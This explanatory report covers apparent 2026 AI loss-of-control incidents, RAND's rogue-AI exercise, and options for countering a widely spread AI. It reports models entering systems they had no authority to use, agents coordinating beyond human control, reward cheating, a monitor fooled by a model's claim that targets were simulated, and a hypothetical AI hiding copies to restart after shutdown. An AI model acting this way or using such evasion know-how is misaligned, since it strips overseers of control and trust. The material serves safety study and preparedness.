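Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, with wide access to its records and staff. The company's own tests already cast doubt on how well it could detect this kind of behaviour. It tested an existing monitor that reviews records after the event on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that its targets were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model doesn't seem to have been trying to mislead anyone, but a model could write the same kind of thing on purpose to mislead its monitors.

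Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour in every incident it tested them on. But the company built them after it knew what had gone wrong. Its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It expects such checks to become harder as models grow more capable, because the models may recognise that they are being tested or find ways around the monitors.

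### The incidents on a warning scale

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that a threat is growing. It proposes six warning levels and seven indicators, such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
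| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is widespread |

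The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta fit best at Level 2. Although they began in controlled tests, which suggests Level 1, several developers found models entering real systems they had no authority to use.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. It clearly shows at least two indicators, because the agents acquired access without permission and coordinated in a way that escaped human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. The agents had also learned during training to seek rewards by cheating, which arguably adds a third, goal misgeneralisation. The incident also caused measurable harm. Those are features of Level 4, but this was a single incident in a test, far from "widespread", and OpenAI regained control. Level 2 with some features of Level 4 seems about right.

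Ratings on the scale depend on what people have already noticed. Someone applying it in early July would not have known about Anthropic's January incident or Google's three in May, and would probably have chosen too low a level. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time to revise the rating, but the agents at Hugging Face needed only 13 hours.

### Early warnings or late ones?

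One can see 2026 as a year when using AI gave people the early warnings they needed. The harm was limited, and the developers made expensive changes afterwards. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It then asked its testing partners to check that environments were sealed and to monitor runs in real time. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

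When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is some sign of better behaviour, but Anthropic is cautious about how well the result predicts behaviour outside a simulation.

But the warnings took weeks or months to come, even inside organisations that know more about AI than almost anybody else. These companies have large security staffs and complete records, and they were running the tests because they already suspected that the models could be dangerous. A hospital with an AI agent in its records system has fewer people to watch it and probably wouldn't know what to look for.

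Testers told the models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards that come with released products. A developer could reply that hospitals don't use models in this condition. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. That is a good reason to think a hospital is less likely to have this particular problem, but it gives little indication of how quickly the hospital would discover a problem that the safeguards missed.

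The dates support the late reading about when developers noticed the incidents. Developers acted within days once they knew, but they mostly found out by searching old records or from somebody else. Searching worked well because the models had left an honest account of what they did, though Anthropic's search still missed one incident the first time. If a model had kept its reasoning vague or deleted its traces, the review of 23 July might have found nothing.

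## RAND's exercise and options for stopping an AI that has spread widely

The developers in 2026 could stop their models once they noticed a problem, because they controlled the computers the models ran on. RAND has studied a harder case, in which AI agents have spread to computers worldwide and no owner can switch them off.

### A cyberattack with no known source

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and had between 11 and 14 participants. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

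When the exercise starts, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the officials learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

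The designers chose the one-week gap, so it isn't evidence of how long identification would take. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own, and investigators might need longer if no developer recognised the agents.

People had installed the vehicles and robots in this scenario, but the AI agents had to break into them. The scenario is therefore closer to Shulman's escaped AI, which spreads through badly guarded computers, than to an AI that turns on the organisations that deployed it. An organisation whose own AI turned on it would at least have a list of the models it had installed.

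The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly so that the agents can't spread | Necessary partner |

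The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan and ask for China's help in locking down networks in the same week. A wrong guess about who was responsible might therefore do more damage than a delay, because it could turn the most important partner into an enemy. The participants did find some steps that made sense regardless, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Officials could take those steps during the investigation, which would shorten the reaction time.

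### What the participants asked for

In every run, the participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to take them offline or how much doing so would harm the public. They would also have needed the cooperation of the companies that built and ran the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an attacker might control the software.

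Participants also wanted a response plan written before the crisis, a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the responders needed.

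Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. But the designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show that a real AI could achieve it. It is better evidence of which tools experienced officials would want but lack, though it doesn't establish that those tools would have worked. RAND planned further runs in which participants might have some of them, such as a quick way to identify the attacker.

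### Electromagnetic pulse

The participants' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it threatened a catastrophe.

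The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would send out a pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could destroy small electronic components. For this to stop an AI, the pulse would have to ruin the computers it runs on or cut off their power.

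A large explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field is weak over most of that area. It exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover its own contiguous territory at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

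They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so the wire in the example would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres may have this kind of protection, while power lines are especially exposed because long conductors pick up more energy. The attack could therefore black out whole regions, depriving people of the electricity and communications they need to fight the AI, and leave many of its computers intact. Those with their own power supply might keep running.

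Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the pulse is probably not a viable option. Officials might need hundreds of warheads if they didn't know which data centres the AI was using, and if they did know, they could cut the power to those buildings instead.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and its existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to carry out a shutdown.

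| Target | What the United States would have to do | How the AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Make nearly all the largest backbone companies withdraw their routes at once | Send traffic through smaller or private networks |
| Domain names | Shut down 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate | Use numerical addresses instead of names |
| Physical connections | Disconnect the most important of more than 1,500 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables and links within countries |

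The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks. Their operators use a common system to announce which addresses each network can reach. If the biggest operators withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no official list of these operators, and most are probably outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it.

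The domain name system converts a website's name into a numerical address. Nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers the system the more practical target. Many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. In the invented three-day attack described at the beginning, that delay would take up a third of the available time. People would then be unable to find websites, but an AI that had stored the addresses could still connect to them.

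Cutting the physical connections would be harder to evade. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection would take too long to be useful, because thousands of people would have to unplug cables at hundreds of sites around the world.

All three methods would hurt people too, because payments, traffic control, industrial equipment and military operations depend on the internet. They also would not remove the AI from computers it had already reached. People would have to find and delete those copies without the internet to coordinate the search.

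### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it.

Both would have to break into computers and survive there, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally, they would have an off switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

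This option might also harm the defenders. The vermin would slow down hospital and company computers as well as the rogue AI. A hunter/killer has to be powerful enough to defeat an unrestricted opponent and still obey people. Vermeer isn't sure that both are possible at once, and a hunter/killer that didn't obey would be a second rogue AI.

He suggests that the hunter might win anyway because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from the machines it had broken into. Prior deployment weakens this argument, because a rogue AI already doing paid work would start with its owners' data centres, and the defenders would have to retake them before using them.

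Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but still thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options. He imagines using the options in layers, with a pulse only as a last resort. He concludes that existing options may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and on planning for one with other countries.

### Smaller measures and when to use them

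Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or splitting up networks. He also left out attempts to deter the AI or persuade it to stop. He thinks these measures are probably critical to any overall strategy, so his pessimism applies to the worst cases, not to every rogue AI.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers much of what Vermeer left out. He sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt society:

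- **Class 0** affects a single data centre at most. The developer can often handle it without outside help.
- **Class 1** shuts down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down essential infrastructure such as power, and might harm billions of people.

He expects the jump from Class 0 to the higher classes to be abrupt, because an AI that has escaped one data centre will probably have spread to many places. He describes a narrow "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has just escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. The small measures work best during this window, but an alarm raised that early might rest on little evidence.

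Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, such as many trading agents driving each other out of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. These can act without waiting for a meeting. Against an AI that is fighting back, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each needing approval from more senior officials. This makes a disastrous false alarm less likely but slows the response.

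He suggests that officials should use a measure only when the incident has done about as much damage as the measure itself would. Under this rule, the more people depended on AI, the later they would respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has done $1 billion of damage when officials first notice it, and that the damage doubles every day. If a shutdown would cost $8 billion, the rule allows it after three days. If the economy depends so heavily on the same systems that a shutdown would cost $64 billion, officials have to wait six days.

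The rule works badly in this example because it is based on past damage. Officials who could see the damage doubling should act on the first day in both cases, since waiting only adds to the total. But they would rarely be certain that it was doubling, and a wrong guess in the second case would cost $64 billion.

Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful by preparing reserves of food, medicine and backup power, so that officials would be more willing to act early. He also wants large power plants to have physical shutdown controls that nobody can override through a computer, and robots to stop working unless people keep renewing their authorisation.

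Stopping the AI would not end the emergency, because it could restart. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that people are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles and restarts the AI. He thinks Vermeer's hunter/killer would be more useful after people have contained the rogue AI. Replacing the infected equipment would be the surest solution, but he doubts anyone would do it except after an enormous disaster.

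### Detection, escalation and containment

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. Escalation means passing the problem to people with the authority to declare an emergency. An AI's prior deployment affects each stage differently.

**Detection** could become slower or faster, depending on how well monitors can interpret the records that a deployed system leaves. Somani and colleagues say that detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring. If someone downloads an open model and modifies it, nobody may be monitoring it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated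 attacks. It caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed 20 all ten times.

**Escalation** would probably slow down. Somani and colleagues found that the industry had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A company that notices something odd may have to persuade its managers, its customers and then a government, all of whom will ask what a shutdown would cost. MIRI's argument that people would not agree to a shutdown applies mainly at this stage. But *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a failure could spread between connected AI systems in minutes, whereas an industrial accident usually takes hours or days.

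**Containment** depends on where the AI is running. If it is still on its owner's machines, containment can be very fast, as with OpenAI's 35-second halt. If thousands of organisations run their own copies, each has to contain its copy or let someone else do it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, and an AI that people put in charge of a power grid has that control as soon as it is deployed.

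So the most reliable effect of prior deployment is to slow escalation. Officials could shorten that stage by agreeing in advance on thresholds and on who has the authority to act, and by practising. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set up clear escalation procedures and train with them regularly.

### Newer plans and proposals

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 for responding to security emergencies in generative AI services. The Chinese authorities also class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. Elsewhere, loss of control has begun to appear in laws and codes. Apollo Research names California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as examples.

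The incidents of 2026 made off switches a political issue in the United States. In August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios explained a month later that a powerful system has no single off switch because it runs across many computers. One product it described, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, blocks the credentials that an AI agent needs for its job. An operator can use it to stop one agent or everything on a company's account. This suits a deployed agent whose access comes from its owner, but it would do little against one that had stolen other people's passwords.

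Axios also mentioned a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Officials could then disable an AI without finding it, provided it ran only on such chips. The countries with access to the chips would have to agree to use the system, and engineers would have to make it very hard to bypass.

Other proposals deal with delays between governments. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* sets out eight criteria for deciding when one country should alert others, and tries them out on real incidents. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting commitments in advance that countries could adopt in a crisis, because improvising everything would probably take too long. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted much the same thing.

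RAND researchers have become interested in surviving incidents as well as preventing them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a central part of a country's AI strategy. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher explains that engineers would build defences on physical and mathematical limits that no AI can get around. This would force an AI to use less reliable methods, such as persuading people, which would give defenders more chances to notice it.

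### How hard would extinction be?

In May 2025, before the exercise report and the paper on countermeasures, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer recounts how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to find a way for an AI to kill everybody. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out.

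They concluded that even all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 people,

when a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The most dangerous possibility was to manufacture a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers accepted that this might disprove their hypothesis, although they weren't sure how AI would contribute to it.

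The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the four conditions that the researchers thought an AI would have to meet:

- It would need the goal of causing human extinction.
- It would have to be integrated with key physical systems, such as chemical plants.
- It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't discover what it was doing.

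Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Each method would also be very difficult to carry out and could not happen by accident.

Prior deployment could satisfy the second condition, because people would connect the AI to those systems themselves. If they also gave it enough robots, it might meet the third. Years of useful work could make people more willing to trust it, which would help it meet the fourth. Deployment would not, however, give an AI the goal of killing everyone.

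*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that a conqueror seldom needs to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands then surrendered. According to the reply, an AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any method and "over any timespan". It could also hire people for work that the RAND researchers thought would require robots.

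The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look easier than it is. The German army had been fighting its way across the country for four days before the bombing, and the Dutch expected it to bomb more cities. An AI would need to pose a comparable threat. But the example supports the general point that people usually surrender long before they are all dead.

A commenter on the post objected that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, so the reply was changing the subject. That is fair to RAND, whose researchers never said that a takeover would be as hard as extinction. But the response window closes when humans lose control, however hard it would be to kill the last survivors afterwards.

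People might not notice when they lose control. Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped write the report on the exercise, has worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on modelling how people could gradually hand their decisions over to AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he warns that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to shape their own future. Losing it might even feel convenient. The officials in Robot Insurgency met because 26 people had died, but if people lost control gradually, officials might never see a reason to meet.
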